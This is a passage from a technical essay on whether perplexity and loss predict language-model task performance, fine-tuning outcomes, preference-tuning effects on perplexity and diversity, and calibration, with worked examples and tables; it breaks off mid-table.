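Even when a tester looks only at the answer, the loss includes more than the choice of answer. Schaeffer and Koyejo split it into three terms. Let $x$ be the question, $y^*$ the exact text of the reference answer and $c^*$ the correct option. Let $F$ be the event that the reply gives one of the options at all, and $Y$ the option it gives. Then

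$$-\ln p(y^*\mid x) = \underbrace{-\ln P(F\mid x)}_{\text{format}}\;\underbrace{-\ln P(Y=c^*\mid F,x)}_{\text{decision}}\;\underbrace{-\ln P(y^*\mid Y=c^*,F,x)}_{\text{rendering}}$$

Suppose the question is which of four cities is the capital of Australia, and the reference answer is the single word "Canberra". A reply might instead discuss the history of the capital without naming any of the cities, which affects the format term. It might name Canberra in a full sentence, which affects the rendering term. With invented probabilities for two models:

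| | Model J: probability | Model J: loss | Model K: probability | Model K: loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Format: names one of the four cities | 0.90 | 0.105 | 0.40 | 0.916 |
| Decision: the city is Canberra | 0.40 | 0.916 | 0.90 | 0.105 |
| Rendering: exactly the word "Canberra" | 0.80 | 0.223 | 0.50 | 0.693 |
| **Total** | 0.288 | 1.245 | 0.180 | 1.715 |

Model J has the lower loss, but if it gives Sydney a probability of 0.45 at the decision step, it will get the question wrong on a multiple-choice test, while model K will get it right. The test forces a choice among the four options and scores only that choice.

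Schaeffer and Koyejo tested how much this matters in practice on a public set of models, made by training the same 24-layer network separately with each of 85 tokenizers, on the same documents in the same order. They compared each model's score on four benchmarks with its bits per byte on the benchmarks' text, including the reference answers.

| Benchmark | Task | Correlation of bits per byte with score |
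|---|---|---|
| BLiMP | Telling grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones | +0.02 |
| MBPP | Short Python exercises | −0.22 |
| HumanEval | Python functions | −0.28 |
| GSM8K | School mathematics problems | −0.30 |

These correlations are far from the −1 we would expect if lower bits per byte reliably meant better performance. Even the strongest correlation accounts for less than a tenth of the variation in scores, and the uncertainty intervals for BLiMP and MBPP include zero. Noise explains some of the weakness, since the scores varied only 1.2 to 2.4 times as much across tokenizers as they would between repeated runs of the same model. But noise can't explain all of it, because BLiMP has the least noisy scores and the weakest correlation.

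Schaeffer and Koyejo then calculated the terms exactly for 49 models on four multiple-choice benchmarks, where each option has only one accepted wording, so the rendering term is zero. In all 16 combinations of model set, benchmark and question style, the format term accounted for more of the difference in bits per byte between tokenizers than the decision term did. In half of these, the models had to answer with an option letter and all performed at chance, so the decision term could vary little. When the models had to give the text of the answer, the decision term accounted for 3% to 46% of the difference.

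Xia and colleagues had seen something similar in the OPT models. As the models improved, they gave more probability to both correct and wrong options, presumably because they were getting better at predicting the general style of an answer. On tasks where accuracy rose suddenly, it rose when the probabilities of correct and wrong options began to separate, at a perplexity of about 8. Before that point, the loss on correct answers improved steadily with no gain in accuracy.

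Schaeffer and Koyejo prove that a better scoring rule can't avoid the problem without a trade-off. If at least two replies lead to the same outcome, no score can both be strictly proper for the exact text (so that only the true probabilities score best) and depend only on the probabilities of the outcomes. The proof compares a model that always answers "Canberra" with one that always answers "It's Canberra". Both give the outcome Canberra a probability of 1, so a score that depends only on outcomes must be the same for both. But if all the true replies are "Canberra", a strictly proper score must be better for the first model.

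One of the main attractions of log loss is that it is strictly proper, so it can detect every error in a model's predictions. This means it also counts differences in wording that don't matter to the user. A tester can instead apply log loss to the outcomes alone, which is strictly proper for those outcomes and corresponds to the decision term. This is easy for multiple-choice questions. But for a program or a mathematical proof, far too many texts lead to a correct result for anyone to add up their probabilities.

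### Base-model loss and the results of fine-tuning

Few people use a base model directly, so a developer choosing between two of them mostly wants to know which will be better after further training. *Can Pre-training Indicators Reliably Predict Fine-tuning Outcomes of LLMs?* (2025) tested whether this can be predicted, using 50 versions of a one-billion-parameter model that differed in pretraining data, objectives and other respects. The researchers fine-tuned every version on example answers and tried to predict which of any two would do better on a range of tasks. Perplexity was misleading, but other measures taken from pretraining cut the error rate by more than half, so information that perplexity missed was available before fine-tuning.

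One thing an average loss can miss is whether a model ever produces a good answer. Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *The Coverage Principle*, study this through Best-of-N, a method that draws $N$ replies from a model and keeps the best. For this to work, the model has to give good replies enough probability for one to turn up in $N$ attempts. The coverage profile measures how often it doesn't:

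$$\text{Cov}_N = \Pr\left[\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\hat\pi(y\mid x)} \ge N\right]$$

Here $\pi$ is the distribution of replies in the training data, $\hat\pi$ is the model, and $y$ is a reply to the prompt $x$ drawn from $\pi$. Coverage, $\text{Cov}_N$, is the share of replies to which the model gives at most $1/N$ of their probability under $\pi$, so a lower value is better despite the name. The part of the loss that a model can reduce is the KL divergence, which averages the logarithm of the ratio $\pi(y \mid x)/\hat\pi(y \mid x)$ over all replies, whereas coverage measures how often that ratio is $N$ or more.

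Suppose only the replies in the data are correct. On every prompt, model G puts 13.5% of its probability on correct replies, in the same proportions as in the data. Model H matches the data perfectly on 90% of prompts, but on the other 10% it gives correct replies a probability of 1 in 22,000.

| | Model G | Model H |
|---|---|---|
| KL divergence per reply (nats) | 2.0 | 1.0 |
| Prompts solved with 1 attempt | 13.5% | 90.0% |
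| Prompts solved with 10 attempts | 76.6% | 90.0% |
| Prompts solved with 100 attempts | over 99.9% | 90.0% |

Model H has the lower loss and does far better with one attempt, but Model G does better with 100 attempts. G is therefore the better choice for a developer who plans to sample many replies and check them. It may also be the better starting point for reinforcement learning, which strengthens good replies that a model already produces some of the time.

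Chen and colleagues found such a conflict when they trained small models on a graph-reasoning task. The KL divergence kept falling during training, but coverage sometimes got worse, and the snapshot with the lowest divergence wasn't the best one for Best-of-N. The two measures predicted success about equally well when the model had few attempts, but coverage predicted it better when the model had many.

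A low enough KL divergence guarantees good coverage, because $\text{Cov}_N \le \text{KL}/\ln(N/e)$. But this divergence is for a whole reply, and it usually grows with the reply's length. At 0.02 nats per token, a 1,000-token reply has a divergence of 20 nats. For 1,000 attempts, the upper bound on $\text{Cov}_N$ is then 3.4, which is uninformative because a probability can't exceed 1 anyway.

The main theorem in *The Coverage Principle* shows that training a model to predict text can improve coverage faster than it improves the loss, with much less dependence on length. Pretraining may therefore prepare a model for Best-of-N better than we would expect from its loss. Testers can't simply replace perplexity with coverage, because calculating coverage exactly requires the true distribution of real text, which nobody knows. Chen and colleagues propose choosing between snapshots with a tournament,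 which needs only the probabilities that the models give to sample replies.

More pretraining can even make the fine-tuned model worse. Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025), in *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune*, applied the same instruction tuning to snapshots of OLMo-1B, an open model with about a billion parameters, taken at different points in pretraining. The base model kept improving until training ended at 3 trillion tokens. But after instruction tuning, the 3-trillion-token version did up to 3% worse at following instructions than the 2.3-trillion-token version, and about 2% worse on several standard benchmarks. It performed about as well as a version trained on half as much text.

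Springer and colleagues blame "progressive sensitivity", meaning that the longer a model trains, the more damage a change of a given size to its parameters does. When they added random noise to the parameters of models with 15 to 90 million parameters, perplexity rose more in those with longer pretraining. Beyond a certain point, the extra damage outweighed the gains from longer pretraining. Fine-tuning had a similar effect. Smaller adjustments during fine-tuning reduced the damage, but sometimes the model learned the new task less well.

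They also analyse a simple linear network that learns the patterns in its data one at a time, from strongest to weakest. Learning a pattern of strength $\sigma$ lowers the loss by $\sigma^2$, but it also gives later noise one more thing to disturb, which adds at least $2d\gamma^2\sigma$ to the loss. Here $d$ is the number of dimensions and $\gamma$ is the size of the noise. Once the remaining patterns are weaker than $2d\gamma^2$, learning another one adds more loss through noise than it removes.

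It isn't clear how much this matters for large models. Springer and colleagues did not see the effect in a seven-billion-parameter OLMo model trained on up to 3 trillion tokens. By the Chinchilla rule of thumb, OLMo-1B was trained on over 100 times the recommended amount of text and the larger model on only about 20 times, so the larger one may not have reached the turning point. The OLMo-1B snapshots also came from a single training run in which the learning rate (the size of each adjustment) changed over time, which could have affected the comparison. The experiments with smaller models removed that complication, and the effect still appeared.

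### When the correlation holds

Some of these studies found correlations above 0.9 and others found almost none. Part of the reason is the range of models they compared. Suppose task scores follow a straight line in the loss, with random errors around it. If the scores on the line have a standard deviation of $s$ and the errors have a standard deviation of $e$, the size of the correlation is

$$|r| = \frac{s}{\sqrt{s^2+e^2}}$$

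In the data of Huang and colleagues, $e$ is 3.1 points and the correlation is −0.93, which makes $s$ about 7.8. With the same line and errors, but models so similar that $s$ was only 1 point, the correlation would weaken to −0.31, which is about what Schaeffer and Koyejo found among models with the same layers and training documents. The 50 versions in *Can Pre-training Indicators Reliably Predict Fine-tuning Outcomes of LLMs?* were also all the same size.

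A narrow range doesn't explain every failure. The models that Bertsch and colleagues trained differed widely, by up to 26.5 points on long documents, but loss failed to predict those differences because it barely measures what caused them. A wide range of scale also doesn't help if the models can't learn the skill from their data, as with the models trained only on web pages.

Loss is therefore most useful for comparing base models from one family, with the same tokenizer and similar data, over a wide range of scale. Under those conditions, a larger training run tends to improve prediction, the choice of answers and the wording together, so an average over all of them improves along with task scores. A developer can then learn a lot from loss about whether ten times as much compute is likely to help. OpenAI's published series meets only some of these conditions, because the tokenizer and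 training data changed over the series.

A buyer choosing between the latest models from two companies is in a much worse position, because the models differ in design and data and their scores are usually close. The results of Huang and colleagues give a rough idea of the risk, if we assume that the errors around their line are independent and follow a bell curve. When bits per character predicts that one base model will beat another by ten points on the benchmarks, the prediction is wrong about 1% of the time. This rises to about 13% for a predicted lead of five points and about 41% for a lead of one point.

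## What preference tuning does to perplexity

Premise 5 is that a perplexity ranking of base models still holds after post-training. Preference tuning is a hard test of this premise because it doesn't train a model to predict text. A model can get better at writing responses that people like while getting worse at predicting what people have written.

### How RLHF works

The older of the two main methods is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Developers usually begin with a model that has already had instruction tuning. Srivastava and Aggarwal (2025), in *A Technical Survey of Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Large Language Models*, and Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment*, describe what follows:

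1. For each of many prompts, people compare two responses and choose the better one.
2. Developers train a reward model, which gives each response $y$ to a prompt $x$ a score $r(x,y)$. They fit the scores to the choices by assuming that people prefer $y$ to $y'$ with probability $\sigma(r(x,y)-r(x,y'))$, where $\sigma(z)=1/(1+e^{-z})$. If one response leads by a point, the formula predicts that people will choose it 73% of the time.
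3. The language model writes new responses, the reward model scores them, and reinforcement learning adjusts the language model to make the following quantity as large as possible:

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[r(x,y)\big]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0)$$

Here $\pi$ is the model being trained and $\pi_0$ is a frozen copy of its starting version. The KL divergence grows as $\pi$ moves away from $\pi_0$, and the constant $\beta$ sets how strongly the objective penalizes this. Srivastava and Aggarwal explain that without this penalty, the model could drift into gibberish that scores well because of flaws in the reward model.

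The best possible $\pi$ has a simple form. It is the starting model with every response reweighted by its reward:

$$\pi^*(y\mid x)=\frac{\pi_0(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}}{Z(x)},\qquad Z(x)=\sum_y \pi_0(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

To see why, solve the first equation for the reward, which gives $r=\beta\ln(\pi^*/\pi_0)+\beta\ln Z$. Putting this into the quantity above turns it into

$$\beta\ln Z(x)-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*)$$

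Training can't change the first term. The second is at its best when the divergence is zero, which happens only when $\pi$ equals $\pi^*$.

### How DPO skips the reward model

Direct preference optimization (DPO) uses the same rearrangement. When people compare two responses to one prompt, only the difference in reward matters, so $\beta\ln Z(x)$ cancels. Developers can therefore replace the rewards with the language model's own log-ratios and train it directly on the comparisons. If $y_w$ is the response people chose and $y_l$ the one they rejected, DPO minimizes

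$$-\ln\sigma\!\left(\beta\ln\frac{\pi(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_0(y_w\mid x)}-\beta\ln\frac{\pi(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_0(y_l\mid x)}\right)$$

DPO and RLHF have the same optimum in theory, but in practice DPO can make both the preferred and the rejected response less probable, as long as the rejected one falls further. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, 2026) cites research in which the probability moved to unintended outputs.

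### The change in loss

For a single response, the loss changes by $-\ln\pi^*+\ln\pi_0$, which equals $\ln Z-r/\beta$. If the responses in a test come from a distribution $p$, the average change is

$$\Delta L=\ln Z(x)-\frac{1}{\beta}\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim p}\big[r(x,y)\big]$$

This is the change for a whole response, so the per-token change is this amount divided by the response's length in tokens. The first term is the same for every response to the prompt. Loss on the test responses falls if their average reward is above $\beta\ln Z(x)$ and rises if their average reward is below it.

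If the test responses are sampled from the starting model, so that $p=\pi_0$, the change in loss is the average of $\ln(\pi_0/\pi^*)$ under $\pi_0$, which is $\mathrm{KL}(\pi_0\,\|\,\pi^*)$. This is never negative, so tuning can't improve the loss on such text, and makes it worse unless every response has the same reward. For other text the change is $\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,\pi^*)-\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,\pi_0)$. A starting model that already predicts the text well has little room to improve, and the tuned model does better only if rewards tend to be higher for responses to which the starting model gave too little probability.

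Here is a prompt with three possible responses and $\beta=0.5$:

| Response | Starting probability | Reward | Probability × $e^{r/\beta}$ | Tuned probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.5 | 1 | 3.695 | 0.881 |
| Second | 0.3 | 0 | 0.300 | 0.072 |
| Third | 0.2 | 0 | 0.200 | 0.048 |
| **Total** | 1 | | $Z$ = 4.195 | 1 |

Treating each response as a single token, the two models have these perplexities on three kinds of test text:

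| Test text | Starting model | Tuned model |
|---|---|---|
| Responses from the starting model | 2.80 | 4.32 |
| Responses from the tuned model | 2.17 | 1.56 |
| Only the first response | 2.00 | 1.14 |

Only the text differs between the rows, yet the ranking reverses. The tuned model has lower perplexity whenever the first response makes up more than about 72% of the test.

Developers usually set $\beta$ much lower, between 0.01 and 0.1 according to Slocum and colleagues, which makes the reweighting extreme. In their example, 80% of people prefer one response and 20% prefer another. With $\beta=0.1$ and a starting model that gives the two equal probability, the optimal model gives the more popular response a probability of 99.9999%. On text that contains the responses in that 80:20 ratio, the optimal model would have a loss of about 2.8 nats, compared with 0.69 for the starting model. So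 preference tuning can raise the loss even on text that matches people's preferences exactly. Real training runs stop before reaching the optimum, so the effect is smaller.

### Base and tuned models on ordinary text

The formula applies to responses to prompts, while most perplexity tests use articles, books and code with no prompt. RLHF never scores a model on that kind of text, so any change in perplexity there is a side effect of adjusting the network's parameters. The size of that change can only be found by measuring it.

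*Predicting vs. Acting* (Li, Shi and colleagues, 2024) compared preference-tuned versions of Llama 2 and OLMo with their base models on nine collections of text. The tuned models had higher perplexity on all nine, including collections of conversations with chat assistants, which are similar to what the tuned models were trained to produce.

Later comparisons gave the same result. Tjuatja and Neubig (2025), in *BehaviorBox*, used about 80 million words of web pages, papers, code, books and encyclopedia articles. *Order Independence With Finetuning* (2025) used WikiText-103. Yuan, Shao and Li (2025), in *Information Capacity*, tested many open models on a mixture of sources. The scores they published for Seed-OSS-36B can be converted back into perplexities.

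| Model | Test text | Base perplexity | Tuned perplexity | Rise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B and its Chat version | Mixed, per word | 9.86 | 13.91 | 41% |
| OLMo 2 7B and its DPO version | Mixed, per word | 9.80 | 12.76 | 30% |
| Llama 2 7B and its Chat version | WikiText-103 | 12.66 | 17.04 | 35% |
| Seed-OSS-36B and its Instruct version | Mixed, per token | 6.1 | 9.2 | 50% |

The rows use different texts and units, so the rises aren't directly comparable. But they are large for changes in perplexity. In Tjuatja and Neubig's data, nearly doubling the size of the base model, from 7 to 13 billion parameters, lowered the loss by 0.11 or 0.12 nats per word. Tuning raised it by 0.26 nats in OLMo 2 and 0.34 in Llama 2.

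Tjuatja and Neubig searched for groups of similar words in similar contexts that one model predicted better than the other. They found that the tuned models still predicted some features of dialogue and conversation better, as we would expect from the formula for text that resembles rewarded responses.

Overconfidence could explain part of the rise, because log loss penalizes confident mistakes heavily. To remove that influence, Li and colleagues used a test that depends only on the order of a model's guesses. They had Llama 2 guess the last word of short narrative passages and counted how many wrong tokens it ranked above the right one. After tuning, the average rose from 7.6 to 10.0 in the 7-billion-parameter model and from 6.2 to 8.6 in the 70-billion-parameter one, so the tuned models were also worse at ranking the possibilities. Still, the larger model's first guess was right almost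 as often, at 66.5% compared with 67.6% before tuning.

### The missing chat template

A more mundane explanation for some of the rise is the chat template, a set of markers that show where each turn in a conversation begins and ends. Developers add these markers to the conversations used in post-training, but a test on plain text leaves them out, so the test text is unlike anything the model has been trained on since pretraining. *PLLuM* (2025), a report on a family of Polish models, attributes a slight rise in its instruction-tuned model's perplexity to this mismatch.

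The missing template probably isn't the full explanation for the tuned models' higher perplexity. If it were, some further training on plain text should fix the problem, but when Li and colleagues trained both the base and the tuned models on text from each of their test collections, the tuned models generally remained worse. In *Order Independence With Finetuning*, further fine-tuning for a different purpose lowered Llama 2 Chat's perplexity on WikiText from about 17.0 to 15.4 or 15.9, depending on the format of the training data, while the base model stayed below 13. The paper suggests that this training may have undone some of the instruction tuning. Neither result shows how much the missing template contributes.

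A tester could measure how much the chat template contributes to the perplexity gap by scoring the base and tuned models on the same text with and without the template, leaving the template's markers out of the loss. Adding the template only for the tuned model wouldn't make the comparison fair. After a marker that opens the assistant's turn, a tuned model predicts a helpful reply, so it would assign a low probability to the first line of a crime novel.

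### Loss of diversity

Tuning makes a model worse at predicting other text but much better at predicting its own. In the three-response example, perplexity on the model's own output fell from 2.80 to 1.56. Yang, Li and Holtzman (2025), in *LLM Probability Concentration*, measured a nearly identical quantity, the branching factor, in Llama models. It is the exponential of the average entropy per token as a model writes, or roughly the number of tokens the model is choosing between. Tuning reduced it by a factor of two to five overall, and at the start of a response it could fall from 12 to 1.2.

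This lack of choice shows in how little the responses vary. Li and colleagues drew 100 responses to each of 80 prompts from a tuned Llama 2 model, and on average the most common ten-token sequence appeared in 60 of the 100. *The One-Word Census* (Parikh, 2026) had 105 language models answer prompts such as "Name a tree" with a single word, eight times each. Oak made up 95% of the tree answers. Parikh also compared the models' answers with records of the examples people give for a category, and the models' answers were more concentrated in 18 of 20 categories.

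Li and colleagues think some of this narrowing may be unavoidable. Their tuned models tended to repeat the same phrases in the same order, with more varied text in between, as if following an outline. They argue that a model has to be able to predict what it will write later to produce a long, coherent response, whereas predicting other people's text well requires spreading probability across the different things they might write. This is a hypothesis, and they leave open how far better training methods could reduce the trade-off.

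Slocum and colleagues attribute the part of the lost variety that comes from preference tuning to the KL penalty. The penalty keeps the model close to its starting point and its responses varied, and a small $\beta$ weakens both effects. They split the penalty into two terms with separate weights, so that developers can increase variety without pulling the model back towards its old behaviour. In a seven-billion-parameter model, this gave more varied responses than DPO and damaged quality less than raising the sampling temperature, which flattens the probabilities of individual tokens.

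### Which stage of training is responsible

Comparing a chatbot with its base model measures the combined effect of every stage of post-training. Yuan and colleagues found larger losses of predictive ability in newer models and attributed these to advanced reinforcement learning, but their main evidence doesn't separate its effect from that of the rest of post-training. They do show that instruction data alone is harmless in at least one case. Adding it to Seed-OSS's pretraining changed the model's loss by about 0.002 bits per token, while post-training as a whole added nearly 0.6.

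Some developers release a copy of the model after each training stage, so researchers can measure the effect of each stage. In *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, Jang, Kim and Lee (2026) asked models to choose at random in stated proportions, such as A 70% of the time and B 30%. They measured the error as the share of probability that would have to move for the results to match those proportions. For OLMo 2, the average error was 0.236 in the base model, 0.321 after instruction tuning, 0.411 after DPO and 0.442 after reinforcement learning with automatic checks of the answers. Instruction tuning and DPO each increased the error by about 0.09.

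The effect can occur without preference tuning. In a Mistral model whose developers describe only supervised fine-tuning (training on example answers), the error rose from 0.20 to 0.45. Extra training alone doesn't always cause the effect. A Qwen model with extra pretraining, mainly on code, had an error of 0.17, slightly lower than its base model's 0.20, while the instruction-tuned version had an error of 0.54.

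Parikh found a different pattern in three other series of released models. Supervised fine-tuning moved them furthest towards the answers that most models give, and the later stages changed little. Karouzos and colleagues offer a way to reconcile such results. They tested the Olmo 3 family on 15 tasks and measured how much 16 responses to the same prompt varied in meaning. The table shows the change at each stage as a percentage of the base model's diversity.

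| Olmo 3 version | Supervised fine-tuning | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Diversity left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero | None | None | −7 | 93% |

The Think version learned from the written-out reasoning of only two other models and lost most of its diversity immediately, so there was little left for DPO to remove. The Instruct version learned from a broader mix and lost more during DPO. The training data therefore seem to matter as much as the method, although the two versions aren't independent, because Instruct began from the fine-tuned Think model. Switching off the Think models' written-out reasoning did not restore the diversity.

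Some loss of diversity is welcome, because a model's responses vary less when it stops making mistakes. When Karouzos and colleagues counted only correct responses, 38% of the drop in diversity remained for short Python exercises, and 83% remained for a test of following precise instructions. These experiments measure variety in a model's own responses, so we can't convert the results into a rise in perplexity on ordinary text. But they make it unlikely that preference tuning causes all of that rise.

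### Low perplexity of generated text

People sometimes measure perplexity on text the model wrote, rather than on human text, and take a low value as a sign of quality. If the same model does the scoring, a low value mostly means that the model assigns high probability to its own output. The tuned model in the three-response example scores best on this test, at 1.56, and would score 1.14 if the software were set to always pick its most probable response, even though the model itself would be unchanged.

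Using another model to score the text avoids this circularity, but perplexity can still fail to track fluency. *On The Effectiveness-Fluency Trade-Off In LLM Conditioning* (Macocco, Rodríguez and colleagues, 2026) studied ways of making models write about a chosen concept, including direct changes to the network's internal activity. OLMo 2 13B supplied the perplexities, and a larger model rated fluency, with which human raters agreed reasonably well. Across 48 combinations of model and method, the rank correlation between perplexity and fluency was 0.

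Repetitive text can have lower perplexity than good writing. One method produced a passage that kept repeating "Carrots are carrot" and had a perplexity of 4.29, while the good question "What is the sound of the carrot?" scored 50.31. After a phrase has appeared a few times, its next repetition is easy to predict, but a short, odd question gives the scoring model almost no context. Some of the more original writing also had high perplexity because of its vocabulary.

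A much simpler measure, the number of different words divided by the total number of words, correlated with fluency at 0.81. It did well partly because repetition was the main flaw in the study's text. A random list of different words would get a perfect score. Macocco and colleagues suggest that perplexity may still be suitable for comparing models, but they didn't test that use, since their results concern the quality of generated passages.

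### What goes wrong in a comparison

A base model usually has lower perplexity on ordinary text than its tuned version, whichever is more useful. On Tjuatja and Neubig's text, the base version of Llama 2 7B has much lower perplexity than the Chat version, but that is a poor reason to choose the base version for answering questions.

A perplexity comparison between two tuned models depends on how heavily each developer tuned its model and towards what. The base versions of Llama 2 7B and OLMo 2 7B differ by 0.5% in word-level perplexity, while the tuned versions differ by 9%. Most of OLMo's lead after tuning therefore comes from post-training, and it doesn't show which model gives better answers. Two tuned versions of the same model can differ far more. If developers lowered $\beta$ from 0.5 to 0.1 in the three-response example, the tuned model's perplexity on the starting model's responses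 would rise from 4.32 to 208, and its average reward would rise from 0.88 to almost 1.

A tester can avoid these distortions by comparing the base models, if they are available. Yuan and colleagues had to leave out OpenAI's gpt-oss and Microsoft's Phi-4 because the companies had not released base versions. If regulators limited AI development by setting a minimum perplexity for finished products, a company could comply by tuning its model harder, without making it less capable. Pachocki's proposal avoids this problem by using base models.

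When perplexity rises after tuning, the model has become a worse predictor of that text. This matters to anyone who needs the probabilities themselves, for example to compress files or simulate how a population would answer a survey. But the model hasn't necessarily forgotten anything. At the optimum, anyone who knew the rewards and $\beta$ could reverse the reweighting and recover the starting model's probabilities. Jang and colleagues found something comparable in GPT-4o. When it played 100 survey respondents one at a time, the distribution of answers was off by 0.46 on average, but when they asked it to describe the distribution directly, the error was 0.22. The model had information about people's opinions that its individual answers didn't reflect.

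However, real networks may also lose information, and the tuned models that Li and colleagues retrained on plain text did not fully recover. A rise in perplexity doesn't prove that tuning has worked, since adding random noise to a network's parameters also raises it. A fall is ambiguous too. In *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026), reinforcement learning with rewards that didn't reflect correctness lowered a Qwen model's perplexity on the answers to contaminated benchmarks, but its perplexity stayed high on a clean one. The paper attributes the fall to memorized answers. OLMo 2's perplexity rose on every benchmark after the same kind of training.

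## What preference tuning does to calibration

Preference tuning also affects how far people can rely on a model's confidence. A model is well calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right, so that when it is 90% confident in each of a hundred answers, about 90 are right. Calibration varies a lot between models. In *Capabilities of GPT-4 on Medical Challenge Problems* (2023), GPT-4 was right 93% of the time on US medical exam questions when it gave its chosen answers an average probability of 0.96. GPT-3.5 was right only 55% of the time at a similar probability.

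A model's confidence can mean several things. At the lowest level it is the probability the model gives to the next token, which perplexity uses. These probabilities are calibrated if, among all the tokens a model gave a probability of 0.3, about 30% came next. On a multiple-choice question with lettered options, the probability of a letter is also the model's confidence in that answer. Confidence is harder to measure on open questions, because a tester has to add up the probabilities of all the wordings of the same answer, such as "Paris" and "It's Paris".

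A model can also express its confidence in words, either with a number ("I am 80% sure") or with a hedge ("I think"). In *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026) point out that a model's token probabilities can be well calibrated while its stated confidence is not, or the reverse. Users normally see only the text, so they depend on stated confidence and hedging.

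### ECE and the Brier score

To calculate the expected calibration error (ECE), a tester sorts a model's answers into groups with similar confidence. If group $k$ holds $n_k$ of the $N$ answers, with average confidence $c_k$ and accuracy $a_k$, then

$$\text{ECE}=\sum_k \frac{n_k}{N}\,|a_k-c_k|$$

Here is the sum for 100 invented answers:

| Confidence | Answers | Correct | Accuracy | Gap | Gap × share of answers |
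|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 50 | 40 | 80% | 0.15 | 0.075 |
| 75% | 30 | 18 | 60% | 0.15 | 0.045 |
| 55% | 20 | 10 | 50% | 0.05 | 0.010 |
| **Total** | 100 | 68 | | | **ECE = 0.13** |

The result depends partly on where the tester draws the boundaries between groups. A bigger problem is that a model can get a perfect ECE without giving any useful information. If this model had reported 68% confidence in every answer, its ECE would be zero, but its confidence scores wouldn't help anyone identify the 32 wrong answers. *Just Ask for Calibration* (Tian, Mitchell and colleagues, 2023) gives the extreme case of a system that gets a perfect ECE by guessing at random on yes-or-no questions and always reporting 50% confidence.

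The Brier score is the average squared difference between the confidence $p_i$ in an answer and the outcome $y_i$, which is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong:

$$\text{Brier}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_i (p_i-y_i)^2$$

Like log loss, it is a proper score, so only the true probabilities get the best expected result. Another common measure is the AUC, here the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. It depends only on the order of the confidences.

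The next table shows the loss for the same 100 answers under three sets of confidences. The loss is the average negative log-probability assigned to each answer's actual outcome (right or wrong).

| Confidences | ECE | Brier score | AUC | Loss (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original: 95%, 75%, 55% | 0.13 | 0.221 | 0.65 | 0.678 |
| Always 68% | 0 | 0.218 | 0.50 | 0.627 |
| Corrected: 80%, 60%, 50% | 0 | 0.202 | 0.65 | 0.591 |

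Always claiming 68% beats the original confidences on loss and on the Brier score, even though it gives no warning about any particular answer. The corrected confidences are better than both. The loss splits into two parts that explain this:

$$L=\sum_k \frac{n_k}{N}\Big[\underbrace{\mathrm{KL}(a_k\,\|\,c_k)}_{\text{miscalibration}}+\underbrace{H(a_k)}_{\text{uncertainty left in the group}}\Big]$$

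Here $H(a)=-a\ln a-(1-a)\ln(1-a)$, and the KL divergence compares the true chances of right and wrong with the claimed ones. For the original confidences, miscalibration accounts for 0.087 of the 0.678 nats. Perplexity is calculated from the total, so it doesn't show how much of the loss comes from each part.

### Why base models tend to be calibrated

Suppose a base model is 70% confident in its answers to a group of questions but right only 60% of the time. Lowering its confidence to 60% would reduce its expected loss from 0.696 to 0.673 nats per question. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (Nakkiran, Bradley et al., 2025) argues that pretraining should already have found any such improvement that is easy to learn. It proves that a model's confidence in its top answer is perfectly calibrated exactly when no adjustment of this kind would lower the loss. The claim that pretraining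 finds the easy adjustments is an assumption, which earlier theoretical work partly supports.

A model writes one token at a time, so to adjust the probability of an answer to an open question, it has to estimate before it starts writing how likely it is to give that answer. The theory therefore predicts good calibration when a base model answers directly, but not when it has to reason its way to an answer.

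Nakkiran and colleagues measured calibration in more than 650 evaluations of models from four families, on trivia, factual questions and mathematics. They drew 50 responses to each question, grouped them by meaning, and took the share of the largest group as the model's confidence. Base models that answered directly were nearly always well calibrated, including those with under a billion parameters. When base models reasoned step by step about mathematics, they became underconfident. On school mathematics problems, for example, the most common answer was almost always right, but its share of the responses was much lower than its accuracy.

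### How a preference reward produces overconfidence

RLHF and DPO don't compare a model's probabilities with how often its answers are right. A model gets the highest average reward by putting all its probability on the highest-reward answer, and only the KL penalty discourages this.

Suppose 70% of raters prefer answer A to answer B, and the base model is indifferent, giving each a probability of 0.5. For the reward model to predict a 70% preference, the gap in reward between A and B has to be $\ln(0.7/0.3)$, or 0.847. With $\beta=0.1$, the KL-regularized optimum from the previous section gives

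$$\frac{\pi(A)}{\pi(B)}=\frac{0.5}{0.5}\times e^{0.847/0.1}=\left(\frac{0.7}{0.3}\right)^{10}\approx 4{,}784$$

The tuned model therefore chooses A about 99.98% of the time. This is a case of a general result by Slocum and colleagues. If a share $p$ of raters prefers a response $y$ to the only alternative, the optimal model gives $y$ a probability proportional to $\pi_0(y)\,p^{1/\beta}$, where $\pi_0$ is the starting model. A smaller $\beta$ raises the raters' preference to a higher power:

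| $\beta$ | Probability of A when 70% of raters prefer it |
|---|---|
| 1 | 70% |
| 0.5 | 84.5% |
| 0.2 | 98.6% |
| 0.1 | 99.98% |

Raters' preferences are not the same as correctness, so calculating a calibration error requires another assumption. Suppose the model faces many questions like this one, and the answer most raters prefer is correct 70% of the time. The base model picks at random, so it is right half the time with 50% confidence, and its ECE is zero. At the optimum, which real training does not reach, the tuned model is right 70% of the time with 99.98% confidence, so its ECE is 0.30. Tuning raises accuracy by 20 percentage points, but it also raises perplexity on the correct answers from 2.0 to 12.7.

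Rewards also affect hedging. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) used an OpenAssistant reward model to score answers with different expressions of certainty, and measured how often people relied on each kind.

| Kind of answer | Reward | People relied on it |
|---|---|---|
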